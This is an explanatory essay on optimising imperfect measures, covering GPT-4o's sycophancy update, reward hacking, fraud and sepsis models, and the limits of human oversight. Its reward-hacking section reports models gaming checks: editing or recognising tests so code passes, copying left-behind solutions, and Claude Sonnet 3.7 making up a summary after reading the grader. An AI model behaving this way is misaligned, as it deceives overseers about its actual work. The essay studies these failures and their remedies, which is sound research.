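Before release, the model did well in OpenAI's standard tests. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users while others kept the old one, and those who got it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. No test measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of a few people's impressions when the test results were good. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

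The A/B test was a weak check for this fault because its measures included thumbs-up ratings and how much people used the chatbot. OpenAI was therefore judging the model partly by the same kind of feedback it had just trained the model to get. Only the expert testers were judging it by something else. A hospital also relies on a weak check if it tests a model that predicts spending only by how well it predicts spending.

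OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong. That night, staff changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then said it would test for sycophancy, let volunteers try some new versions early, and give more weight to the judgement of people who had used the model. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems such as sycophancy or unreliability, even when the A/B results look good. This gives testers' doubts a formal place in the decision, although OpenAI's managers still decide when a doubt is serious enough to block a launch.

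### When a program keeps the score

In many kinds of reinforcement learning, the reward comes from a program rather than people's opinions. For coding tasks, the program usually runs a set of tests and gives a reward of 1 if the model's code passes and 0 if it fails. The model can earn the reward by solving the task or by passing the tests without solving it. Researchers call the second method reward hacking.

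Suppose a model makes an honest attempt at a coding task 99 times in 100, and 30% of these attempts pass the test. Otherwise, it writes code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer, which always passes. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average reward is 0.307. A common training method makes each kind of attempt more or less likely according to how far its reward is above or below this average. The trick always scores 0.693 above it, while honest attempts score a mean of 0.007 below it. The trick therefore becomes more common, even though no developer wanted it and the model rarely used it at the start.

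*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tests whether this habit carries over to new tasks, using eight settings, five of which involve no coding. In one, a model handles customer service and has to send each customer a link for rating its work. The researchers checked whether it left out the link more often for angry customers. In another, a model has to record sales but can reach its quota only by including invalid ones. In a third, a model has to summarize several articles, one of which is an empty file, and is told that the scoring program checks only for an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring program and then made up a summary of the missing article.

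The researchers compared four pairs of models with published parameters. In each pair, the second model was made by giving the first further reinforcement learning on reasoning problems such as mathematics and code. The second model gamed the tasks more often in all four pairs, by 32% to 170%. An increase of 170% would take a model from gaming 10% of tasks to 27%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others.

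Part of the increase may come from greater skill. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that the earlier models sometimes made too little progress on a complicated task to cheat at it. The pair with the smallest increase was an imperfect comparison, because its first model had already learned from the written reasoning of other models. Still, the customer service and sales settings are close to ordinary office work. An organisation that judged such a model by its ratings or sales total could see those figures rise while the service stayed the same or got worse.

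### What the remedies cost

The most obvious remedy is to use more than one measure. If the bank runs two independent trials of each letter and averages the results, the winner of 100 is worth about 2.05 instead of 1.77. This takes twice as many trials. It also works only if the errors are independent, and an infuriating post can attract clicks, replies and long viewing times at once. Surveys of what users want to see would have different errors, but users answer few of them, so platforms find them harder to learn from than clicks. Somebody also has to set the weights, and an extra signal can dilute a useful one, as happened in GPT-4o's training.

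A held-out check is a test that plays no part in the tuning. If the bank tries the winning letter on new customers, the new score will be about 1.77 on average, which is the letter's true average. But if the bank ran a new trial of the letter with the illegal threat, customers would again pay promptly. To detect the problem, the bank would have to delay its decision for months while it counted complaints. A held-out check also becomes less reliable the more it is used. If the bank retests its twenty best letters and picks the winner, the retest has become a target too.

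*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this trade-off in coding models. It altered the tests in standard coding exercises so that they contradicted the written instructions. The models were told to follow the instructions, so any model that passed had cheated. On one set of realistic software repairs, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, but the models then solved fewer of the original, unaltered tasks. Letting the models read the tests but not change them restored performance on the original tasks and prevented cheating by editing a test, though the models could still cheat by writing code that recognised the tests.

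Organisations can also limit how hard they tune. Across the models Zhong and colleagues tested, allowing several attempts with feedback, instead of one, raised the pass rate on the original repairs from 80% to 83%, but raised cheating on the altered ones from 33% to 38%. A developer who allows only one attempt gives up the extra passes to avoid the extra cheating. For the bank, the right limit depends on whether any letters contain the threat, which it may not know. Testing 10 letters instead of 100 loses 0.68 points of quality if the only errors are due to luck, but avoids a much larger loss if some letters contain the threat.

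Another option is to let the model stop and ask for help. When the researchers allowed models to flag a task as faulty, GPT-5's cheating fell from 54% to 9%, though the change did much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Stricter instructions spare people the work of handling flagged tasks, but they are less dependable. They cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% on short exercises, but only from 66% to 54% on the realistic repairs. General training in good behaviour may not be enough either, since *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports that training a model's character beforehand did not prevent reward hacking.

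*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, warns that penalising detected cheating during training also rewards cheating that the detector misses, so the behaviour may become harder to spot without becoming rarer. METR thinks it safer to repair the scoring program whenever someone finds a way round it. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes repairs of this kind. Its models had copied finished solutions left in the training environment, so the developers removed the copies and protected the test files. Such repairs take skilled work for each environment, and developers can make them only for the tricks they have already found.

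## How does the purpose of deployment change what a system does?

A score affects people only once an organisation acts on it. Somebody has to decide whom to score and what happens to people with high scores. These decisions make up a system's deployment purpose, and they can make the same model harmless in one office and harmful in another.

### What a flag triggers

Suppose a benefits agency runs a fraud model on 10,000 recipients, of whom 2%, or 200 people, have committed fraud. The model flags 80% of the fraudsters (160 people) and 10% of everyone else (980 people). Of the 1,140 people flagged, 86% are innocent, because honest recipients outnumber fraudsters by 49 to 1. Statisticians call the 2% the base rate, and it is easy to overlook when a supplier quotes only the 80% and the 10%.

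The flags are still informative, because 14% of the people flagged have committed fraud, compared with 2% of all recipients. Whether 14% is good enough depends on what the agency does with a flag. Suppose each correct flag saves the agency £2,000. If a flag prompts a phone call, and the call is enough to uncover any fraud, a false flag costs perhaps £50 in staff time and annoyance. If a flag stops the payment, an innocent family may fall behind with the rent and have to borrow, at a cost of perhaps £3,000.

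| What a flag triggers | Gain from 160 correct flags | Cost of 980 false flags | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A phone call | £320,000 | £49,000 | +£271,000 |
| A stopped payment | £320,000 | £2,940,000 | −£2,620,000 |

The agency could raise the threshold so that the model flags fewer people, perhaps 30% of the fraudsters and 0.5% of the rest, which is 60 correct flags and 49 false ones. Stopping payments would then lose only £27,000, but phone calls would gain less than half as much as before. A threshold can therefore suit one use of a model but not another. With these figures, a call is worthwhile if the chance of fraud is above 2.4%, while stopping a payment is worthwhile only if it is above 60%.

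The table also adds together money that belongs to different people. The agency saves the £2,000, but the family bears most of the £3,000. A manager who looks only at the agency's budget would see a gain of £320,000 from stopping payments.

The result also depends on whom the agency scores. Suppose it runs the model only on people whose declared earnings conflict with their tax records, and 30% of them have committed fraud. Out of 10,000 such people, the model flags 2,400 fraudsters and 700 others, so only 23% of those flagged are innocent. This assumes that the model has the same error rates in the new group, which hospitals have found is not a safe assumption.

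### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. Hospitals therefore have good reason to accept some false alarms.

Epic's first sepsis model, released in 2018, scored only 0.63 in an outside test, well below what the company had claimed. The score is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and was right about only 12% of the patients it flagged. Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient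 Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version gave scores from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests several reasons for the poor results. One is that the first version used antibiotics as an input. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics because they already suspect sepsis, so a patient's score could rise after the doctor had noticed the problem. That might look like a successful prediction in old records, but it doesn't help a doctor who needs a warning.

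Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using records of their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems that had all made this adjustment. To compare the systems fairly, they found the threshold for each one at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
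|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of ranking a sepsis patient higher | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases (out of 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts to check for each case in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Alerts to check for each case during the whole stay | 8 | 4 | 7 | 4 |

The second version did better than the first at all four, and broadly matched Epic's figures of 0.83 to 0.86. But the thresholds are not interchangeable. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases. Wong and colleagues think the model is probably better at detecting infections patients already have when they arrive than those they develop in hospital, which are more common in large specialist centres.

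The last two rows of the table show the effect of purpose. A hospital that wants to send a doctor to patients who may develop sepsis in the next 12 hours must handle 21 to 35 alerts for each real case. If it only wants a list of patients for nurses to watch during their stay, the number falls to 4 to 8. Neither use helps some patients who arrive already very ill. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, and this advice ruled out 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

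Even the definition of sepsis depends on what a hospital wants the model for. Dutta and colleagues ran the second version at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system without showing its predictions to staff. Over almost 200,000 visits, its performance score was 0.94 under a definition based on the one hospitals use to report quality of care, 0.89 under the definition researchers usually prefer, and 0.85 under a definition designed for public health statistics. Under the researchers' definition, its performance score for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments but 0.76 in intensive care.

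Neither study measured whether the alerts save lives. Wong and colleagues note that hospitals commonly adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients. In August 2025, Epic said 95 healthcare organisations were using the second version, while more than 100 were still using the first.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Between 2013 and 2019 the Dutch benefits agency, then part of the tax authority, used a model to choose which applications its staff should check. In the same period the authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes parents who had to repay large sums immediately because of a missing signature or a late payment to a nursery. Some lost their homes, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The model, the officials and the law contributed to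 the harm in different ways, although people often describe the affair as an algorithm accusing families.

The model ranked applications for rent and childcare benefits. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter from a finance minister to parliament, explains that the agency trained the model on past applications that staff had found correct or incorrect. Every month, the model scored each new or changed application from 0 to 1, and the agency sent the highest-scoring ones to its staff. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of scores were below 0.2. The number of applications staff checked depended on how many staff were available, so the same score could lead to a check in a quiet month but not in a busy one.

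One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and a "no" raised the score. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, imposed fines totalling €2.75 million, partly for this use of nationality. *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality* (O'Sullivan, 2026) claims that the system penalised people with dual nationality. But according to the ministry, having a second nationality did not change a Dutch citizen's score. The confusion may come from the agency's records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, a separate violation covered by the same fines.

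Staff then decided what to do with each application without seeing the score or the reason for the check. If they found something wrong, they had to ask the applicant for documents. If the documents did not arrive, or the agency failed to record them properly, the applicant could wrongly lose money. New applicants might wait several months for their first payment. Amnesty International says the agency suspended the benefits of everyone the model selected, but the ministry says existing payments continued during a check and only requested increases had to wait.

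The law made these checks much more dangerous. The ministry accepts that the rules were harsh and officials applied them strictly, so a small mistake could lead to a large repayment. Amnesty International adds that the tax authority had to recover enough money to pay for its fraud operation, which gave it an incentive to pursue people whether or not the accusations were correct. The agency evaluated the model's technical performance and financial returns, but the ministry admits that it gave too little thought to the model's purpose and overall results.

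*Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a later study by the agency, helps to separate these causes. It reports that the model selected almost 93,000 applications, and that staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of cases. The researchers compared a sample of 1,200 of these applications with 1,200 that the agency had selected in other ways, and found no sign that staff treated the model's selections more harshly. Staff had telephoned the applicant or a third party, such as a nursery, in 140 of the model's cases and 83 of the others. Among the sampled childcare applications that the model had selected, 221 people had not fully answered a request for information, and only 71 of them received a reminder.

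The agency conducted this study of itself, though two outside professors checked the design and results. The study did not examine whether the model had selected the right people, and its comparison group for rent benefit turned out to be unsuitable. Still, it suggests that the agency treated parents much the same however it had chosen them. Of the more than 80,000 people the model selected, about 5,500 were later officially recognized as victims of the affair. Tens of thousands of parents were wrongly accused, so the model probably did not select most of them.

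The model selected which people would go through a harsh process. The 1,000 childcare applications it scored highest came disproportionately from single parents, people without Dutch nationality and families with incomes below €20,000. The high rate of reductions does not prove that the model was accurate, because a parent who lost money over a missing document might have been entitled to all of it. The agency also used the results of these checks to train later versions, so its mistakes could become examples of "incorrect" applications.

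In 2020 the agency's management decided that the model did not do enough to help staff tailor their response to each case. The agency planned a successor to help it choose between personal assistance, a letter, a correction and other responses. It had used the old model to improve the ranking of applications, but had not done enough to keep the checks from harming honest people who had made a mistake.

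### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's welfare department knew this history when it designed its Smart Check model. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city followed most of the usual advice on responsible AI. It consulted outside experts and benefit recipients, tested for bias and chose a model that people can read. Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, but not nationality, gender or age.

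The system's purpose was to replace the caseworker who decides which welfare applications need investigation. Under the procedure in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, one official would check each flag, a second would investigate if necessary, and a third would decide on the benefit, so a flag could not stop a payment by itself. But investigators could demand bank statements, summon people to interviews and visit their homes unannounced, and applicants might have to wait longer for their money.

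The city considered these consequences when it chose a measure of fairness. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that officials wanted the share of people needlessly investigated to be the same in each group. In early tests, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The developers changed the weights of cases in the training data, and most of the gap disappeared.

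The city then used the new version on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, although the aim was to flag fewer, and it was hardly any better at finding applications that needed investigation. The bias had also reversed, so Smart Check was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. In November 2023 the city ended the project, which had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from Deloitte.

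The model probably flagged too many people because the city had trained it on past investigations, and more than half of those cases were labelled "investigation worthy". Caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports' figures imply that the original model flagged 44% of the Dutch applicants who needed investigation and 26% of those who did not. In the underlying data, 47% of Dutch applicants needed investigation, and 40% of the flags were wrong. If only 7% needed it and the error rates stayed the same, the model would correctly flag 31 of every 1,000 applicants and wrongly flag 240, so 89% of its flags would be wrong.

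This is only an illustration, because the pilot used a different version and nobody knows whether caseworkers' 7% was the right figure. But Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold of 0.56 was probably too low and that raising it would have been easy. The reversed bias was harder to explain or repair, and some of it may have been chance in a fairly small pilot. The project's manager wanted about another year to work on it.

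In March 2022, before the city ran any of these tests, an advisory council of benefit recipients and their advocates called the plan disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Smart Check was also looking for honest mistakes, so the base-rate problem was slightly less severe than that figure implies. The council's more basic objection was that such an experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights, and a better threshold would not have answered it. O'Sullivan similarly argues that a system can treat groups equally and still do harm if its purpose is punitive.

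The process was still biased after the city dropped the model, because it went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, describes going back to them as a decision in its own right. He has a point, because nobody had made a comparable attempt to correct the caseworkers' bias. But the city had promised a system that would investigate fewer people and treat them more fairly, and the pilot achieved neither. Stopping was reasonable, and the pilot let the city stop before it put every applicant through the model.

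Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it did not build a model to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Such a model might use much of the same data and make just as many mistakes, but a person it wrongly flagged would only receive an unnecessary letter. Missing someone who needed help would be the more serious error, so the city would have good reason to set a low threshold for flagging people.

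### Reusing a model for another purpose

An organisation can change a model's purpose without noticing. In 2024, a Dutch parliamentary inquiry, quoted in the benefits agency's study, found that the childcare model was originally meant to identify applications likely to contain mistakes, but that its users confused mistakes with fraud. The purpose may never have been entirely clear, since the government had presented the model in 2013 as one of its measures against organised fraud.

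The difference matters because the same score can be a good reason for one response and a bad reason for another. The agency's staff had noticed that applicants without Dutch nationality sometimes struggled with the forms. If a model learns this pattern, a high score may correctly identify someone who needs help with a form, but it isn't evidence of dishonesty. The agency used the scores to select applications for checks and also in partnerships with other bodies. The accounting firm PwC found that the use in partnerships had not directly led the agency to cut or stop benefits. Still, anyone who received a score without knowing its original purpose could easily have misread it.

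Epic built its model to predict sepsis, so a hospital can check how well it does that. The developer of a general-purpose model, such as the large language models behind chatbots, does not train it for one decision. The deployer, the organisation that puts the model to use, chooses the purpose. A council, for example, might ask a language model to rate letters from housing applicants for urgency, so that staff can read the most urgent first. If the council later falls behind and sends a standard refusal to everyone with a low rating, it is using the ratings to decide housing applications. It has not changed the model or the instruction, so nothing in the software would alert the developer or prompt a new test.

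The council knows how a wrong refusal would affect a family, but it probably knows little about the model's training data or the kinds of letter the model tends to misread. The developer may know more about the model's weaknesses but has never seen the council's letters. Neither can get an error rate for housing applications from published results on law exams or programming tasks.

The deployer can measure the error rate itself, but this is harder when the outcome is rare. Suppose a benefits office tests a language model on 500 past files, including 10 cases of fraud. The model flags 8 of the 10 and 49 of the other 490. The office has a fairly good estimate of the share of innocent people the model will flag, between 7% and 13%. But with only ten cases of fraud, the share of fraud it will catch could plausibly be from 44% to 97%. To test the model on 100 cases of fraud, the office would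 need about 5,000 files, and somebody would have to determine whether each one involved fraud.

A silent trial like the one at Mass General Brigham costs less if the office is already investigating cases for other reasons. Staff work as usual while the software stores its answers for later comparison. This protects people during the trial, but Amsterdam's experience shows that good results before launch may not last once a model handles live applications, so the office would still need a limited pilot and continued checks for drift.

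In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) recommends that public bodies set limits before deployment on what a system may optimise and when it may act without a person. The council could allow staff to use the urgency ratings only to decide which letters to read first, and require a new test for any other use. Such a rule would be easy to write, whatever else the law requires, but somebody would have to enforce it when the backlog grows.

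## Can a human reviewer keep control?

Organisations often try to control an automated system by having a person watch it, judge its outputs and step in when something looks wrong. This is usually called human oversight. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why the job is harder than it looks. She wrote about industrial plants and aircraft, where computers had taken over routine control and left people to deal with whatever went wrong.

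A company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". If engineers can fully specify the rules, the computer applies them faster than a person can and uses more factors, so the operator cannot check each decision in real time. She can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if the company bought the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why it should rely on hers to check the result.

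The operator also has to pay attention to something that rarely goes wrong. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. To keep operators alert, some managers make them write readings in a log, but she points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

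Skills also fade without practice. An expert who has spent years watching a controller may be a beginner again when she has to take over, just when something unusual has happened. Bainbridge worried that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on what they had learned by running the plants by hand, experience their successors would never get. A bank that keeps a few of its loan officers to review the software's decisions could have the same problem when they retire.

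### When supervisors stop checking

People tend to check a machine less as it proves reliable. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that it is rational to turn to other work when a system is nearly always right. If nothing bad happens for a while, people can develop what psychologists call "learned carelessness".

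Lapses in human review are most dangerous when a system is good but not excellent. People watch software closely if it often fails, and if it almost never fails, their inattention hardly matters. Software between these extremes is right often enough to win people's trust and wrong often enough to do harm. Research on pilots, drivers and ships' crews suggests that people also check less when they have other tasks at the same time. Experts seem to be about as prone to this as novices, and training does not reliably prevent it. If a bank improves its lending model, its reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

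One way around the problem is to give the person her own part of the decision. Software could check that an applicant's payslips match the income he declared, while a loan officer decides whether a recent fall in that income is likely to last. The officer then has real work to do and keeps her skills. But this works only if the software is extremely reliable at its part, because otherwise someone has to supervise it again.

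### What a reviewer needs

Sterz and colleagues treat reducing risk as the main aim of oversight, and set out four conditions for a reviewer to be effective. She must be able to change the outcome, which they call causal power. She must know enough about the case and the system to see when to use that power. She must be able to make a decision and act on it, which they call self-control. Finally, she must want to do the job properly, which they call having fitting intentions. How much of each she needs depends on the setting.

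*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, calls the third condition "agency". It stresses that reviewers must be able to overrule the system without fearing reprisal from their employer.

A reviewer can seem able to intervene when she isn't. Sterz and colleagues give the examples of a stop button that doesn't work and a workplace that ignores the reviewer's objections by default. Officials applying Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework were in this position when the software cancelled payments automatically. Self-control can fail because a reviewer is exhausted or the work is so dull that anyone's attention would drift. Intentions can conflict when one person has two jobs, as when a recruiter must invite only the best candidates and also correct any unfairness in how the software ranks them.

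A measure that improves one condition for oversight may worsen another. Reviewers may take more care if they have to justify their decisions, but if they have to file a report only when they overrule the software, they may approve decisions they doubt. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) therefore treats oversight as a problem of job design, and suggests that reviewers are more likely to have good intentions when their work is motivating and satisfying.

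According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. An organisation therefore cannot fairly blame a reviewer for an error she had no means of finding or correcting. People in that position seem to feel the same way. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that overseers without a meaningful choice felt less informed and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one.

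### Doctors with a wrong suggestion

To measure automation bias, researchers deliberately give people wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 scans on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks, with suggested ratings from an AI system. EDPS reports that the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their experience. The trade journal Diagnostic Imaging notes that the study did not include radiologists working without AI. The study shows that radiologists were less accurate with wrong suggestions than with right ones, but not whether they would have done better alone.

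When an AI is wrong, reviewers may do worse partly because they examine less of the evidence, not only because they defer to the AI after examining it. In a separate study, described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly gave the all-clear. The readers also spent less time looking at those scans.

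In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for imaginary patients. Each clinician saw 17 cases, five without advice and 12 with a recommendation that supposedly came from a machine-learning model. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves and made a third of them wrong. Some came with an explanation, such as four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the recommendation. Five specialists had rated every drug for every patient as 0 (worst), 0.5 (fair) or 1 (best).

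| Who chose the drug | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians without advice | 0.357 |
| Clinicians with correct advice | 0.384 |
| Clinicians with wrong advice | 0.299 |
| Clinicians with wrong advice and four facts from the history | 0.262 |
| Clinicians with advice, all cases | 0.356 |
| The recommendations by themselves | 0.667 |

Advice did not improve the clinicians' overall score, although the recommendations were much better than their own choices. A correct recommendation raised the score by 0.027, which was too little to distinguish from chance, and a wrong one lowered it by 0.058. Correct recommendations were twice as common as wrong ones, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. The clinicians were about as confident after wrong advice as after none, so they had no sense of doubt to warn them.

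The safer conclusion from this experiment is that explanations did not protect clinicians from wrong advice. EDPS goes further and uses it to argue that simple explanations can encourage people to rely on bad advice. When the advice was wrong, the list of four facts was the only type of explanation with which clinicians scored significantly below their unaided score, at 0.262. But they scored 0.298 when wrong advice came with no explanation, and the difference between the two scores could be chance.

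Ignoring the advice did not help either. Clinicians who said they were extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who knew nothing about it. Yet accuracy tended to fall as familiarity rose, because most of the advice was right. The experiment was harder than real practice in one respect, because the researchers labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, so clinicians could not learn how much to trust any one model.

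### Recruiters and lenders with a biased one

A larger experiment, for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether reviewers prevent discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do timed addition and decide how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers then trained models to predict how well each person did. A "generic" model, whose inputs included gender and nationality, strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. They also trained a "fair" model without those two inputs.

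In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking saw 12 pairs of these people and chose one from each pair, as if hiring or lending. They earned more if the person they picked had done well. About a third worked alone, a third saw the fair model's grades and a third saw the generic model's. The researchers told those who saw grades which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

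The professionals were just as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Those who worked alone slightly favoured women, but those with the generic model discriminated against women. The fair model removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

However, the professionals often went against the grades. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. Most would have earned more by always following the grades. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. The result is still worrying because it suggests that a biased model can tilt decisions across a whole organisation even when staff disregard much of what it recommends.

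Afterwards, the researchers interviewed 13 of the participants. The interviewees saw their role as representing their employer, and would put the company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the software, and complained that they never found out whether their decisions had turned out well. The views of 13 volunteers can't be generalized to the other participants, but they suggest that a reviewer may have the power to correct a bias and not see doing so as her job.

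Participants in a hiring experiment at the University of Washington showed less resistance. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes how they chose three of five candidates to interview, with simulated AI advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased by race. Four of the five candidates had equal credentials. Participants may have adopted the bias so readily because the files of two equally good candidates give a reviewer no reason to reject the recommendation.

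All these researchers knew the right answer or the direction of the bias because they had arranged it, but an employer usually knows neither. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that proving a reviewer gave in to automation bias requires knowing what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. According to the paper, expert testimony is the only workable way to prove it for now.

### Authority on paper

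Unlike Robodebt, Poland's system for profiling job seekers kept a person in charge of each case. According to the EDPS, the public employment service used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three categories, based on data such as their age, education and work history. The category determined how much help a person could get. Job centre advisers supervised the algorithm and had formal authority to change its classification.

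In practice, the advisers had little chance to overrule the system. They had too much work, poor training and no clear rules on when or how to do so. The way the system presented its results also made it hard to tell whether they suited the person being advised. Some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. The software allowed advisers to disagree, so an inspector who looked only at its design would have concluded that the safeguard worked.

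In 2020 England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school-leaving grades according to each school's past results, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external group of expert advisers, but EDPS reports that the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help review it, and Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement.

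### How many errors survive a review

A simple calculation shows how a reviewer's time, accuracy and freedom to disagree combine. Suppose software makes 1,000 benefit decisions a week and gets 50 of them (5%) wrong. One reviewer working 35 hours a week has about two minutes per case. If a proper check takes ten minutes, she can check 210 cases and has to accept the rest unchecked. Assume that she recognises 70% of the wrong decisions she checks but also mistakenly doubts 2% of the right ones, and that she acts on only half of her doubts because her manager dislikes overrides.

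The 210 cases contain about 10.5 errors. She recognises about seven and corrects between three and four. Among the 200 or so correct decisions, she mistakenly doubts four and changes two. The week ends with 48 wrong decisions instead of 50. In general, the number of errors that a review removes is

N × c × f × [e × d − (1 − e) × w]

where N is the number of decisions, c the share she checks and f the share of her doubts that she acts on. The software's error rate is e, the share of errors she recognises is d, and the share of correct decisions she mistakenly doubts is w.

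| Errors before review | Share checked | Share of doubts acted on | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 21% | half | 4 | 2 | 48 |
| 50 | 21% | all | 7 | 4 | 47 |
| 50 | 100% | all | 35 | 19 | 34 |
| 200 | 100% | all | 140 | 16 | 76 |
| 10 | 100% | all | 7 | 20 | 23 |

Time and freedom determine how much effect the review has, but the part in square brackets determines whether that effect is good. In the last row, the software is wrong only 1% of the time, and the same careful reviewer more than doubles the number of errors. To avoid adding errors, she would have to doubt no more than about 0.7% of correct decisions. This illustrates Bainbridge's point that a better machine needs a better supervisor. Automation bias makes this worse, because d is likely to fall as errors become rare.

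However, some errors do more harm than others, as with fraud flags. Wrongful refusals do the most harm, so if reviewers can overturn only refusals, review could be worthwhile even if it increased the total number of errors.

The agency would also do better to choose which cases she sees. Checking all 1,000 properly would take about five reviewers. Suppose instead that the software picks out its 210 least certain decisions, which contain 30 of the 50 errors. A single reviewer who is free to act on all her doubts would correct 21 errors and add about four, leaving 33, which is about as good as five people checking everything. But she would never see the other 20 errors, which the software made with high confidence. EDPS warns that automated systems often cannot detect the limits of their own abilities, so the strangest cases may be among those 20.

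### Do oversight rules excuse bad systems?

Ben Green thinks rules requiring human oversight can themselves cause harm. Sterz and colleagues report that he analysed 41 policy documents from around the world and found that they commonly restrict fully automated decisions or require human discretion. Critics such as Green say there is little evidence that people can reliably do what such rules require. Requiring human review may then mainly make a flawed system look legitimate. An agency could buy a tool that it would not run unsupervised, and cite the reviewer whenever somebody objects.

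IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, seems to fit this argument. According to EDPS, its recommendations were sometimes unsafe or incorrect, and its suppliers relied on doctors to catch the mistakes. Many doctors lacked the time, the tools or enough understanding of the system to challenge it.

Koulu (2020), in *Human Control over Automation*, similarly argues that official European documents on trustworthy AI promoted human control without taking account of research on its shortcomings. She also warns that once a legal system adopts human control as a central safeguard, it becomes harder to ask whether that control works. People would then have a right to a human reviewer who may not be able to protect them.

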